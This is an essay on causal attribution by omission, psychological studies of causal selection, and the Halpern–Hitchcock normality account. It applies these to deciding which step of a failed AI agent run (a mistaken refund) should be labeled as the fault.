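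In *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021) extended this work with three more experiments and again found that both the physical situation and people's expectations affected judgments. They propose that expectations matter because they influence which alternatives people imagine. On their account, an omission seems more causal the more certain people are that acting would have changed the outcome. For K, a norm could therefore both single out the check from all the other things the agent did not do and help specify what a proper check would have involved. The simulation in these experiments does only the latter, since the question already names the omission.

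### Brakes that nobody repaired and nobody applied

Legal scholars often discuss a case in which a company rents out a car without repairing its defective brakes, and the driver never tries to brake and hits a pedestrian. Neither omission is a but-for cause of the accident, because the driver would not have used the brakes if they had been repaired, and the defective brakes would not have worked if the driver had used them.

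The example takes its name from a real case, but the usual description of that case is wrong. Sayre (1928) wrote in the court's opinion in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* that the evidence about whether the brakes were defective was in "irreconcilable conflict". Some evidence suggested that the driver had sped over a crowded crossing without trying to brake. The Supreme Court of Alabama reversed the judgment against the rental company because the trial court had refused two jury instructions that fitted this evidence. It did not decide what follows if both omissions occurred. Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, acknowledges in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (2025) that he and others misdescribed the case. The version with two omissions is best treated as a hypothetical.

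Scholars disagree widely about when an omission can be the step at fault. *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, by the philosopher Enno Fischer, reviews the debate and offers a simple model of a car accident. In the model, the brakes work if the company repairs them and the driver applies them, and the car hits the pedestrian if the brakes do not work. The company's failure to repair the brakes and the driver's failure to apply them play the same part in these equations, so the Halpern–Pearl definitions treat them as they treat P and M. The legal scholars David Fischer and Jane Stapleton think norms or policy have to settle such cases. Abrams thinks the case is not one of factual causation at all, because it involves omissions.

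Wright has given two opposite answers. For many years he held that only the driver's omission was a cause, because it preempted the company's. Since 2022 he has held that the company's omission takes priority. In 2025 he argued that the cause is the first omission that makes braking irretrievably fail, and that "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." If the brakes were defective, braking had failed before the driver needed to brake.

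The dispute is partly about where in the process the failure occurred. The defect came first in time, but braking begins with the pedal, so if the driver never presses it, the process never reaches the defect. Fischer argues that it is hard to find a suitable model in which one omission preempts the other. We can get this result by adding a variable for "the brakes failed when the driver pressed the pedal", which did not happen. If we hold that variable at its actual value and suppose the driver brakes, the car stops, so only the driver's omission is a cause under the modified definition. But if we instead add a variable for "working brakes went unused", which also did not happen, only the company's omission is a cause. Since both variables seem equally reasonable, I don't think either model shows that one omission preempted the other.

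Wright contrasts the braking case with a recent one in Florida, where a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a crash. The driver had bent down to pick up a phone. The car did not make sure he was watching the road, and he could override its automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Wright considers the driver's inattention a but-for cause, provided he would otherwise have had time to stop. He says the same of the car's failure to stop by itself. On this view, avoiding either failure would have prevented the crash.

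If the shop's checking tool were broken and approved every amount, the refund run would resemble the braking case. Making the check would not have prevented the wrong refund, so K would not be a but-for cause. The record would not show that the tool was broken, because the agent never used it. Someone could find out by inserting the check and running it. The shop would then have to repair the tool as well as make the agent use it.

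### What happens when labels put omissions at the end

Researchers who label failed runs for a benchmark usually need one step number per run, so they need a rule for assigning each omission to a step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how much can depend on that rule. They studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

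They call a step decisive if it is the agent's first change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. The decisive errors discussed earlier, by contrast, need not make success impossible. To find the decisive step, they replay the run up to each point and then apply the correct actions. In the refund run, the decisive step would presumably be the payment, R, if the shop could not get the money back. This method would not identify the skipped check.

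Most of their failed runs had no such step. The agent stopped while the task was still possible, often by handing the customer over to a human. Replay found a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures in their main set (11%), or 36% on the airline tasks and 2% on the retail ones. For the remaining runs, the label goes to the point where the agent gave up, meaning the handover or the last use of a tool, which is usually at or near the end.

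A rule that always names the last step therefore does very well without reading the run. The table compares it with two other methods on a separate set of runs by two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One method picks the step where the agent's internal state was most unusual. The other uses a language model to read the run and judge which step was at fault.

| Failed runs | Always the last step | Internal state | Judge, not told the labeling rule | Judge, told the rule |
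|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 8B model | 96% | 12% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Airline, 8B model | 88% | 53% | 41% | 85% |
| Airline, 70B model | 67% | 31% | 5% | 31% |

Some of the last-step rule's success is trivial, because 13 of the 110 retail failures and 14 of the 34 airline failures by the smaller model consisted of a single step. But most of it comes from how the labels assign omissions to steps. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the 38 failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time, and random guessing was right 43% of the time.

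Telling the judge that an omission belongs at the give-up point made it much more accurate on both sets of airline runs and did not make it worse on any run. Much of its apparent error was therefore a disagreement about where to put the omission. Another judge, GPT-4o, seemed to look for an early root cause. On the 32 longer runs by the 70B model, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label only 6 times. Even when told where omissions belong, the first judge still did far worse on the 70B runs than a rule that always names the last step.

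How often the problem arises depends on the agent, the task and the definition used. On the same airline tasks, the share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from 35% for one agent to none for another. On telecommunications tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, it was 87%. Among 198 failed runs of a coding agent, 7.6% had reached a point of no return if the reference repair had to make the tests pass, but 52.4% had if the repair only had to fit the changed code.

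Labels from other sources leave methods more room to outperform a fixed guess. On one part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, while the best published system reaches 52%. But always naming the second step on that part scores 26%, slightly more than the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

A label could avoid much of this trouble by naming the missing act and the steps at which it would have helped. For K, the label would be "check of the amount, steps 5 to 7". A judge would be right if it reported the missing check at any of those steps, but wrong if it named step 7 because of the payment.

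## Which of several causes do people pick out, and why?

People who label a failed run usually choose one cause from several. Psychologists call this causal selection. A forest fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, so both pass the but-for test, yet almost everyone says the match caused the fire. Psychologists have studied this mostly by having people read a short story and then say what caused the outcome, or how much they agree that a particular event caused it.

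### When the outcome needed both events

The best-known of these stories is the pen case, which Knobe and Fraser published in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professors take them too, despite her reminders. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. She would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one. But people agreed more strongly that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

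*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several follow-ups. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, people were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In another version, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors weren't allowed to but always did. People still tended to name the professor as the cause, so in this case the rule outweighed what usually happened. In a study of abortion and euthanasia, people with opposite moral views also made opposite causal judgments about those who performed the procedures.

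What people pick as the cause also depends on what usually happens, which is presumably why they name the match and not the oxygen as the cause of a fire. Being unusual or breaking a rule seems to make an event look more causal when the outcome would not have happened without it.

An abnormal event also makes the other causes seem less important. Kominsky and colleagues tested this effect, called causal superseding, in experiments published in 2015 and described by Icard and colleagues. In one story, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11, which was unlikely, than when he needed more than 2. In both versions, he needed heads to win and the coin had the same odds.

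Rules have the same effect. In one scenario, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector that needs two people to trigger it. People saw Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there. When Kominsky and colleagues changed the detector so that one person was enough, Suzy's rating no longer dropped when Billy broke the rule.

### When either event was enough

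Icard and colleagues used the motion detector story and seven others, in which a person or event was normal in one version and abnormal in another. In the first experiment, Billy either followed or broke a rule, and in the second, an event was either usual or unusual. Each participant read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy, or the event, caused the outcome. Excluding people who misremembered the story left 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

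| What participants rated | Outcome needed both events | Either event was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy, breaking a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy, following the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unusual event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Usual event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The left-hand column repeats the pattern of the pen case. The right-hand column shows the opposite effect, which nobody had predicted. When Suzy's presence would have been enough without Billy, he seemed less of a cause if he broke a rule. So people favor the abnormal event as the cause when the outcome needed both events, and the normal one when either was enough.

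### Where the reversal comes from

Icard and colleagues had derived this reversal from a theory before they tested it. They suppose that someone who judges whether C caused E imagines alternatives to what happened, and imagines normal ones more often than abnormal ones. In some of these alternatives C does not happen. The person then asks whether C was necessary, keeping the rest of the actual situation as it was. In other alternatives C happens again, and the person asks whether it was sufficient, letting everything else vary. The causal strength of C is the average result of these checks:

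κ(C, E) = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

P(C) measures how readily people imagine C happening, so it is high if C is usual or proper. Let A be the other event, and suppose both happened.

If the outcome needed both, C was necessary (1), and it is sufficient whenever A also happens, which has probability P(A). Therefore

κ = (1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)).

If either was enough, C was not necessary (0) but was sufficient (1), so κ = P(C).

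Suppose one event has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. If the outcome needed both, the rare event scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and the common one 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If either was enough, the rare event scores 0.1 and the common one 0.9. The formulas also account for superseding. P(A) appears only in the formula for outcomes that needed both events, so an unlikely A lowers C's score in that case. Kominsky and colleagues found no such effect when either event was enough.

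The reason rules affect what people imagine is less obvious. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, compare imagining alternatives to watching someone work through a difficult puzzle. At each step we think of other moves the person could have made, especially good ones, because we are interested in the solution. We do this whether or not we think the person was likely to make them. The comparison fits the labeling of agent runs quite well, since someone reading a failed run is looking for what the agent should have done.

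*Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, by Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, tested two finer predictions of the formula in a further experiment, and the ratings of its 1,008 participants supported both. Breaking a rule raised a person's rating more when the other person had also broken one, and superseding was weaker when both had.

### A hundred versions of one lottery

Most of these studies compared only a likely event with an unlikely one. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities in small steps. In their scenario, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking, and gets a green one from the left box and a blue one from the right. In the first experiment he needs both colors to win a dollar, and in the second either is enough. Participants saw how many green and blue balls the boxes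 held and rated how much drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. Each color's probability took ten values from 0.1 to 1, giving 100 combinations. The two experiments had 999 and 1,013 participants, most of whom rated five combinations.

The second experiment found the same main pattern. When Joe needed both colors, people rated green as more causal the rarer it was and the more common blue was. When either color was enough, they rated green as more causal the more common it was. But they also rated green slightly lower as blue became more common, although Icard's formula gives green the same score however common blue is.

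People seem to treat an event that always happens differently from one that happens nine times out of ten. When Joe needed both colors and every ball in the left box was green, the average rating of green was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend in the other combinations. This tendency may be why few people would name R, the payment that ends every completed refund.

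Icard's measure correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 when Joe needed both colors and at 0.64 when either was enough. A much simpler measure, how much the event raised the probability of the outcome, also reached 0.73 in the first experiment but did clearly worse in the second.

These correlations are with average ratings, and individual ratings varied a great deal. In the first experiment, about 70% of the average ratings were between 4 and 6 on the original nine-point scale, but only 20% of the individual ratings were. The pattern therefore predicts the average rating of a large group better than it predicts one person's rating.

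### A rival model: correlation across imagined alternatives

Tadeg Quillien proposed another measure in 2020. On his account, people also imagine alternatives, but they judge how much changing C would change E on average across them, measured in standard deviations, rather than checking necessity and sufficiency separately. If nothing influences both C and E, this measure is the correlation between them. C is a good cause if, across the situations people imagine, E tends to happen when C does and not otherwise.

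For two independent events with probabilities p for C and q for A, the correlation is

√[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)] if the outcome needed both, and

√[p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)] if either was enough.

Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, add that people imagine alternatives close to what actually happened. In their model, a person imagining an alternative keeps each event's actual result with probability s and otherwise draws a result using the event's usual probability. An event that happened and has a usual probability of p therefore happens in a fraction s + (1 − s)p of the alternatives. A value of s = 0.73 best fitted their experiments.

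| Event | Icard's measure | Correlation, s = 0 | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, rare event (0.1) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Both needed, common event (0.9) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Either enough, rare event (0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Either enough, common event (0.9) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The two models give the same order in both structures, so the classic stories can't be used to choose between them. The correlation model has one advantage in the lottery, which is that its second formula falls as q rises, matching the small drop in green's rating as blue became more common. Quillien and Lucas found that both models also fitted the data well in nine earlier studies, including one on how much each state that Joe Biden won had caused his victory in 2020. They therefore designed games in which the models make different predictions.

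In the first experiment, a player draws one ball from each of four boxes and wins if at least three are colored. Two boxes have one colored ball in ten, and the other two have nine in ten. The player draws a colored ball from all four, so no single draw was necessary. Icard's measure then reduces to the probability of the cause, P(C), times its sufficiency, and favors the likely draws. The correlation model favors the unlikely draws, because in most imagined rounds the player gets both likely balls and still needs one of the unlikely ones. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average rating of 6.45 out of 9 and the likely ones 5.35.

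This result limits the simple rule about normal and abnormal causes. People preferred the abnormal draws even though the player had more than enough colored balls, so the reversal doesn't always happen when an outcome has more causes than it needs.

The second game has three boxes, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls are colored, and the player needs two colored balls to win. When the player got three, people rated the draw from the 50% box highest, at 6.52, ahead of the 5% box at 5.52 and the 95% box at 5.12. When the player missed at the 95% box and got the other two, people rated the 5% box highest, at 7.65, ahead of the 50% box at 6.36. The probabilities were the same in both cases, so the correlation model explains the change by assuming that people imagine alternatives close to what happened. After seeing the player miss at the 95% box, they imagine more rounds with that miss, and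 in those rounds the player can't win without a colored ball from the 5% box.

The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and the average ratings in the later games. Each correlation is based on only five to eight averages.

| Game | Participants | Correlation model | Icard's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colored balls from three boxes | 542 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| One ball of each of two colors, from three boxes | 545 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
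| A pinball machine with three flippers | 357 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The correlation model did better overall, but Icard's measure beat it in the middle row. Icard and colleagues left the definitions of necessity and sufficiency open for more complicated cases, so other definitions might make their measure work in the games where it failed.

The pinball game resembles the template case, in which the agent entered a wrong amount that a template would have filled in anyway. A top flipper sends the ball to one side, where a second flipper directs it into a winning bucket. The ball never reaches the flipper on the other side. When that unused flipper pointed away from a bucket, people rated the top flipper 7.11 out of 9 on average as a cause of the win. When it pointed towards one, so that the player would have won either way, the average was 4.95. People seem to discount a cause that had a working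 backup, but they still treat it as a cause to some degree, even though it fails the but-for test.

Neither model is a complete test of causation. On its own, the correlation model would assign Billy some credit for the bottle that Suzy broke, because his throw would often have mattered. Quillien and Lucas assume that people have already separated the causes from the non-causes and are deciding which causes to stress. Tests such as the Halpern–Pearl definitions are meant for that first step.

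### What the models miss when people have to infer the causes

Participants in these experiments knew everything that had happened. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley withheld some of this information. In one of their stories, a contestant on a cookery show passes if they finish a dish in time and the judge likes it. Participants could see which dishes the contestant had finished and whether they had passed, but not what the judge had liked. They knew how often each of these things usually happened, and chose one event as the explanation.

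The 284 participants again tended to pick the rarer of two observed causes when all the events had happened. But the full model fitted their answers less well than a version without its causal-selection part (correlations of 0.74 and 0.78). That version chose among the actual causes by how likely they were to have happened. One reason for the difference was that people chose an event they had to infer 61.2% of the time, more often than the full model predicted. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may do this to spare the listener from having to make the inference.

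People who read agent runs are in a similar position. The record shows the agent read the old policy, but it may not show whether the agent noticed the date on the page or assumed the policy was current. If annotators share the preference for inferred causes, they might write "the agent assumed the policy was current" instead of naming the step where it opened the page. That could be a better explanation, but it is harder to check and to assign to a step.

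### Does "caused" just mean "is to blame for"?

A simpler explanation of the pen case is that people disapprove of the professor and say so in causal terms. This idea comes in three versions, which Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, distinguish:

- People want to blame someone, and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it.
- The ordinary word "cause" has a moral component, so saying that someone caused an accident is partly saying that they are responsible for it.
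- The word is ambiguous, and in stories like these people take the question to be about who is accountable.

The reversal Icard and colleagues found is difficult for all three. Billy did something wrong in both versions of the motion detector story, but when one person was enough to set off the detector, his wrongdoing lowered people's rating of him as a cause. Blame should have raised his rating, or at least not lowered it. Unusual events also produce the same pattern as broken rules, so disapproval can't be the whole explanation. Icard and colleagues allow that blame may play some part. In the one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less, perhaps because people don't like to give a wrongdoer credit.

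Güver and Kneer have evidence that imagined alternatives do not fully explain which causes people pick out. In one of their stories, Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles a pedestrian, who steps into his way, and they collide. Most people name the cat as the cause, but if a rule forbids rollerblading on the path, most name Mark. Imagined alternatives explain this change well, because Mark would not have hit anyone if he had kept to the rule. They do not explain why breaking a rule matters when the rule had nothing to do with the collision, such as a duty to wear a helmet, or had no point at all, such as a ban on skating in a grey shirt. Over five experiments with 2,688 participants, participants still judged people who broke such rules to be more causal than people who broke none. The effect remained when Güver and Kneer took account of whether the person had foreseen or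 wanted the harm, or should have foreseen it.

They conclude that blame biases causal judgment. Mark would still have collided in a different shirt, so imagining that he had obeyed the rule should show that breaking it made no difference. This is a serious problem for the counterfactual models, but it may not refute them. Mark could also have obeyed the rule by staying off the path in his grey shirt, which would have prevented the collision. Whether the result counts against these models depends on which way of obeying the rule people imagine.

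Both accounts could apply to the same answer, since imagined alternatives explain the reversal and blame may explain why pointless rules matter. Woodward (2026) argues in *What Explains Causal Selection* that singling out one cause is only one kind of causal judgment, and that the influence of social norms on it does not make causal claims in general any less objective. For example, two annotators could agree that the wrong refund depended on K and still disagree about whether K was *the* cause.

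### Do people name the earlier act or the later one?

Rules for labeling agent runs often favor the earliest error, but people's preference depends on how the events are connected. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) reviews earlier studies which suggest that people name the first event when each one triggers the next, as with falling dominoes, and tend to name the last when the events are independent. The paper's example of independent events is a fish that dies because the mother, the children and the father each feed it on the same day.

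Reuter and colleagues tested the independent case with people's actions. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company, and unknown to anyone, the central computer sends an empty email whenever two people are logged in at once. 1,283 people each read one of 18 versions of the story and said who had caused the outcome. When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 81.5% answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5% said "both" and 43.9% named the later one.

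Breaking a rule had a much larger effect. In some versions, the company let only Alice use the computer in the mornings, so that someone was always free to answer the phone. When Zoe logged in anyway at the same time as Alice, 80.4% named Zoe alone. When Zoe logged in first and Alice followed the rule but logged in second, 62.7% still named Zoe alone and only 14.7% named Alice. The rule had nothing to do with emails, although Zoe would have prevented this one by obeying it.

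The outcome also mattered. When logging in together deleted important customer emails and nobody had broken a rule, the share of participants who answered "both" fell from 81.5% to 48.6%, and the share who said neither woman had caused it rose from 11.1% to 43.2%. Other participants, who rated blame, assigned almost none to either woman. Reuter and colleagues point out that neither a desire to blame nor a sensitivity to norm violations predicts this. Some people may have heard "Who caused it?" as an accusation and declined to accuse anyone. This explanation is closest to the view that the word "cause" is ambiguous.

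Quillien and Lucas explain the preference for later events as they explain their other results, by proposing that people more readily imagine a recent event going differently. If that is right, people should favor the earlier event when either event alone was enough to cause the outcome.

### What to expect from people who label failed runs

The refund run combines the two structures, because the wrong refund required the skipped check (K) but only one of the two misreadings (P and M). To see what the models predict, suppose again that the agent misreads the date 70% of the time and skips the check 90% of the time, and also that it opens the old policy 20% of the time. The payment is taken as given. For Icard's measure, a mistake's sufficiency is the probability of a wrong refund if that mistake happens and the others vary as usual.

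| Mistake | Icard's measure | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| P (old policy) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| M (misread date) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| K (skipped check) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Both models rank the skipped check (K) first, although skipping it is the most common thing this agent does. It ranks first because each misreading made the other unnecessary, while nothing made up for the missing check. Of the two misreadings, both models rank the more common one higher.

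If the agent had read the date correctly, the wrong refund would have required both the old policy (P) and the skipped check (K), and both models would rank P first. On Icard's measure, P would rise from 0.18 to 0.98, while K would stay at 0.78. On the correlation model, P would score 0.82 and K 0.34. We would then expect people who know this agent's habits to name the old policy, which is the unusual mistake, rather than the skipped check, which is the familiar one.

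These scores depend only on how often the agent makes each mistake. Skipping the check also breaks the shop's rule, which should raise K's score in both cases, though neither model gives the size of the increase. If Güver and Kneer are right, people might also blame a formatting violation for a failure it did not contribute to.

The models could also explain why careful annotators who agree on every fact about a run might still choose different steps. Someone who has read hundreds of this agent's runs knows that it nearly always skips the check, but someone reading one for the first time may find the omission shocking.

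Order should also matter. K did not result from either misreading, so if people treat an agent's steps as they treat Alice and Zoe, they should be more inclined to pick K because it came later. R passes on the wrong amount, as a later domino passes on the fall, so people should pick a misreading instead. Some methods for AI agents make roughly this distinction between origins and carriers. If so, a benchmark rule that always picks the earliest error would match people's preference when one error leads to the next, but go against it when the errors are independent.

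Annotators may not want to name a single step. *Plural Causes* proposes that people's causal judgments can pick out combinations of events. In its example, someone gets a stomachache after eating two pieces of pudding, and it may be most natural to say that the two together caused it. An annotator of the refund run might similarly prefer to name both misreadings, or a misreading and the skipped check, but couldn't do so on a form with room for only one step number.

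None of the experiments described above used people who label agent runs, so these remain predictions. Existing benchmark labels can't easily test them, because the runs differ in too many ways and the annotators were already told what to look for, such as the most serious mistake. A better test would be to give annotators the same run and tell some of them that the agent often skips the check and others that it almost never does. A second version of the run, with the date read correctly, would show whether their preference changes as predicted.

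The experiments also tested only people, so they don't show whether language models that judge runs have the same preferences. Naagarajan and Streif observed that GPT-4o tends to choose very early steps. This looks more like a search for the first mistake than like people's preference for the later of two independent acts, but their tests did not vary how normal the steps were. One could give a model the four versions of the motion detector story and see whether its rating of Billy rises and falls as people's did. New stories would be better, since the published ones and their results may be in the model's training data.

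## Should a fault test depend on what is normal, and on what the agent knew?

When an outcome needed several events, people tend to single out the one that was unusual or against the rules. We could treat this as a fact about people and leave the definition of a cause unchanged. Some theorists instead include normality in the definition, because they think the equations alone sometimes give the wrong answer.

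### An antidote without a poison

In a standard example, known as bogus prevention, an assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the victim's survival, since there was no poison to neutralize.

Let A be 1 if the assassin holds back, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Then V = A or B, and all three are 1. The amount in the refund run has the same equation, W = P or M, with the same values. The original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions count the old policy as a cause, so they must count the antidote as one too. Under the modified definition, the old policy and the antidote are each part of a joint cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*,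 call this the problem of isomorphism. It arises for any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values.

The problem also arises when assigning credit for successful runs. Suppose the agent reads everything correctly, works out the right amount and makes the check. Either the right amount or the check is enough for the right refund to go out, so the check counts as a cause of the success even though there was no error to catch.

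### Ranking the alternatives

Halpern and Hitchcock add an ordering of worlds by normality, where a world gives a value to every variable in the model. They write s ≽ s′ if s is at least as normal as s′. As a rule of thumb, s is more normal if some variables have more typical values in s than in s′ and none have less typical ones. If some variables have more typical values in s and others have more typical values in s′, the two worlds are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them. A variable usually counts as behaving typically if it follows its equation.

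They then add a requirement to AC2(a), the part of the 2005 definition that asks for a contingency in which the outcome depends on the candidate. The world that shows this dependence, called a witness, must be at least as normal as the actual one:

AC2(a), extended: [X ← x′, C ← c] ¬φ, and s ≽ s*,

where s is the witness and s* the actual world. The idea comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Miller, who observed that people tend to undo the exceptional parts of a story and leave the routine ones alone. Halpern gives the example of a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. We blame the traffic, though he could also have left at 5:20.

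In the coffee example, poison and antidote are both atypical. The actual world contains only the antidote, and the witness contains only the poison. The two worlds are incomparable in normality, so the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's restraint has the same witness, so it is not a cause either, a result Halpern and Hitchcock don't find especially counterintuitive.

For the refund run, let the shop's rules decide what is typical.

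| Candidate | Witness | Compared with the actual run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or M | The agent reads both the policy and the date correctly | More normal | Cause |
| K | The agent makes the check | More normal | Cause |
| R | The agent never issues the refund it owes | Less normal | Not a cause |

R still fails the test if we also correct the policy in its witness. The witness would then have a more typical policy but a less typical payment than the actual world, so the two worlds would be incomparable.

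The ordering also lets us grade causes by their most normal witnesses. In the refund run this does not put K ahead of P, because P's best witness leaves the check skipped and K's leaves one misreading in place, and someone has to decide which is less normal. Halpern and Hitchcock make such a decision in a legal example where Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob carelessly failed to notice the gasoline, they rank his carelessness as less abnormal than Anne's negligence, which makes her negligence the better cause. If he acted out of malice, his malice is the better cause.

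Another of their examples is a chain in which someone lights a match aboard a ship, a cask of rum ignites, the ship burns, the insurer suffers a loss and one of its executives kills himself. The match led to his death only because rum and other flammable material were nearby, this insurer covered the ship and the executive was unstable. The insurer's loss led to his death only because he was unstable, so the loss is the better cause of his death. The length of the chain doesn't matter by itself. For agents, this counts against always naming the earliest error. A slip that did harm only through a series of freak tool failures would rank below a later error that would have done harm in almost any circumstances.

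### What a learner takes from a mark on the payment

Dropping R matters most when an agent learns from the marked step. If the payment is the marked step, the simplest lesson it can learn is to stop issuing refunds.

Suppose again that the agent opens the old policy 20% of the time, misreads the date 70% of the time and skips the check 90% of the time, independently. In 1,000 returns like this one, it calculates the wrong amount 760 times and sends 684 wrong refunds. An agent that learned not to pay would send none of these, but it would also withhold the 316 correct refunds, whereas one that learned to make the check would send the right amount to all 1,000 customers.

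A mark meant for K can also train the wrong behavior. In the nine-step version of the run, the agent's last chance to check was step 7, where it paid. If a training program makes the recorded text of step 7 less likely, it makes paying less likely, whatever the annotator meant. Rewarding runs in which the agent checks and then pays would counteract this, but this agent checks only one time in ten.

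A written diagnosis avoids some of this because it can name the missing act. Qi and colleagues turned their diagnoses of failed runs into guidance and had agents retry the same tasks, which raised success by 10.80% on average. Lessons pooled from a small set of earlier failures raised success on other tasks by 5.70%. Their system chose the annotated step only about a third of the time on average across seven sets of runs, so guidance can apparently help without always matching the annotation.

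Halpern and Hitchcock cite two possible reasons why a notion of cause might include norms. We name causes to find good places to intervene, and we look for dependences that carry over to other situations. Withholding the payment serves neither purpose, because it would have prevented this wrong refund but would itself be the failure in an ordinary run.

### Do norms belong in the definition?

Many philosophers would accept everything said about R and still call it a cause. They hold that norms affect which cause we choose to mention but have no bearing on causation itself. David Lewis called such choices "invidious discrimination" and set them aside.

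Woodward adds that some judgments about particular causes seem to ignore normality altogether. For example, Suzy's rock broke the bottle whether she throws rocks every day or has never thrown one before. He cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions in which how often each event usually happened made no difference to judgments about preemption. Participants gave the preempting event the highest possible rating and the preempted event a rating of zero.

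Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective. Once we have chosen suitable variables, there is a correct set of equations for them, and we can test it by intervening. They see no reason why actual causation, a more specialized notion used to assign responsibility after the event, should be equally objective. They think the two sides disagree only about where to draw the line between causation and selection.

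I think it is safer to apply the norms in a separate, later step when diagnosing agents. One of the better repairs for the refund run is a payment tool that refuses unchecked refunds, but that is a change at R, and nobody will look there if the definition has already removed R.

The normality requirement also works badly for credit. Suppose the agent misreads the date but makes the required check, which catches the error. The check saved the run, but the witness for this is a world in which the agent skips it. That world is less normal than the actual one, so the check does not count as a cause of the success. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar objection about a dam that holds in exceptionally heavy rain. They suggest that what is typical for the dam could depend on the rain, since it would not be atypical for a dam to break in such weather. That reply doesn't help here, because misreading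 a date doesn't make it proper to skip the check.

The other main objection is that one can choose an ordering to fit the verdict. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, complain that assumptions about what is normal "come close to a free parameter". They would instead leave possibilities that nobody takes seriously out of the model. In their version of the unwatered plant, the bystander is the Queen of England. If the model leaves out the possibility that she waters the plant, only the gardener's omission remains as a cause.

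Bogus prevention has a solution of this sort, which Halpern and Hitchcock call arguably preferable. We add a variable N for "the antidote neutralizes poison", which is 1 only if both antidote and poison are in the coffee, and let V = A or N. With N held at its actual value of 0, the victim's survival depends on the assassin alone, and the antidote is no longer a cause or part of one. Adding a variable for "the check corrects an error" works the same way for a check that found nothing.

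One of Halpern and Hitchcock's own examples lends some support to the complaint. Two bodyguards want to look like heroes, so the first puts an antidote in a drink and the second then adds poison. The second would not have added the poison without the antidote. Most people say that the antidote did not save the victim, but the equations match those for Suzy and Billy. If we rank poison and antidote as atypical, the antidote counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this ranking a subtle mistake and instead rank the second bodyguard's possible policies, from never adding poison, through adding it only after the antidote, to adding it regardless. The antidote then no longer counts as a cause. This ranking is sensible, but it is hard to tell whether anyone would have chosen it without knowing the verdict it had to produce.

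The same refinement changes the verdict on R in the refund run. The shop requires a check before payment, so what is typical for R could depend on K. Once the agent had skipped the check, the rules required it not to pay. R's witness is then more normal than the actual run, so R is a cause. The two verdicts come from two correct descriptions of the shop's rules, "pay what you owe" and "don't pay without a check".

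Halpern and Hitchcock answer that people can defend and criticize an ordering on rational grounds. Their earlier paper, *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), makes the same point about models. A lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must be able to justify the model, and the opponent needs to know which criticisms of it are legitimate. In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, the philosopher Enno Fischer adds that deciding which possibilities are serious also requires a view of what is normal. Someone who thought watering was the Queen's job would leave the gardener out of the model, and that odd opinion would distort all of it.

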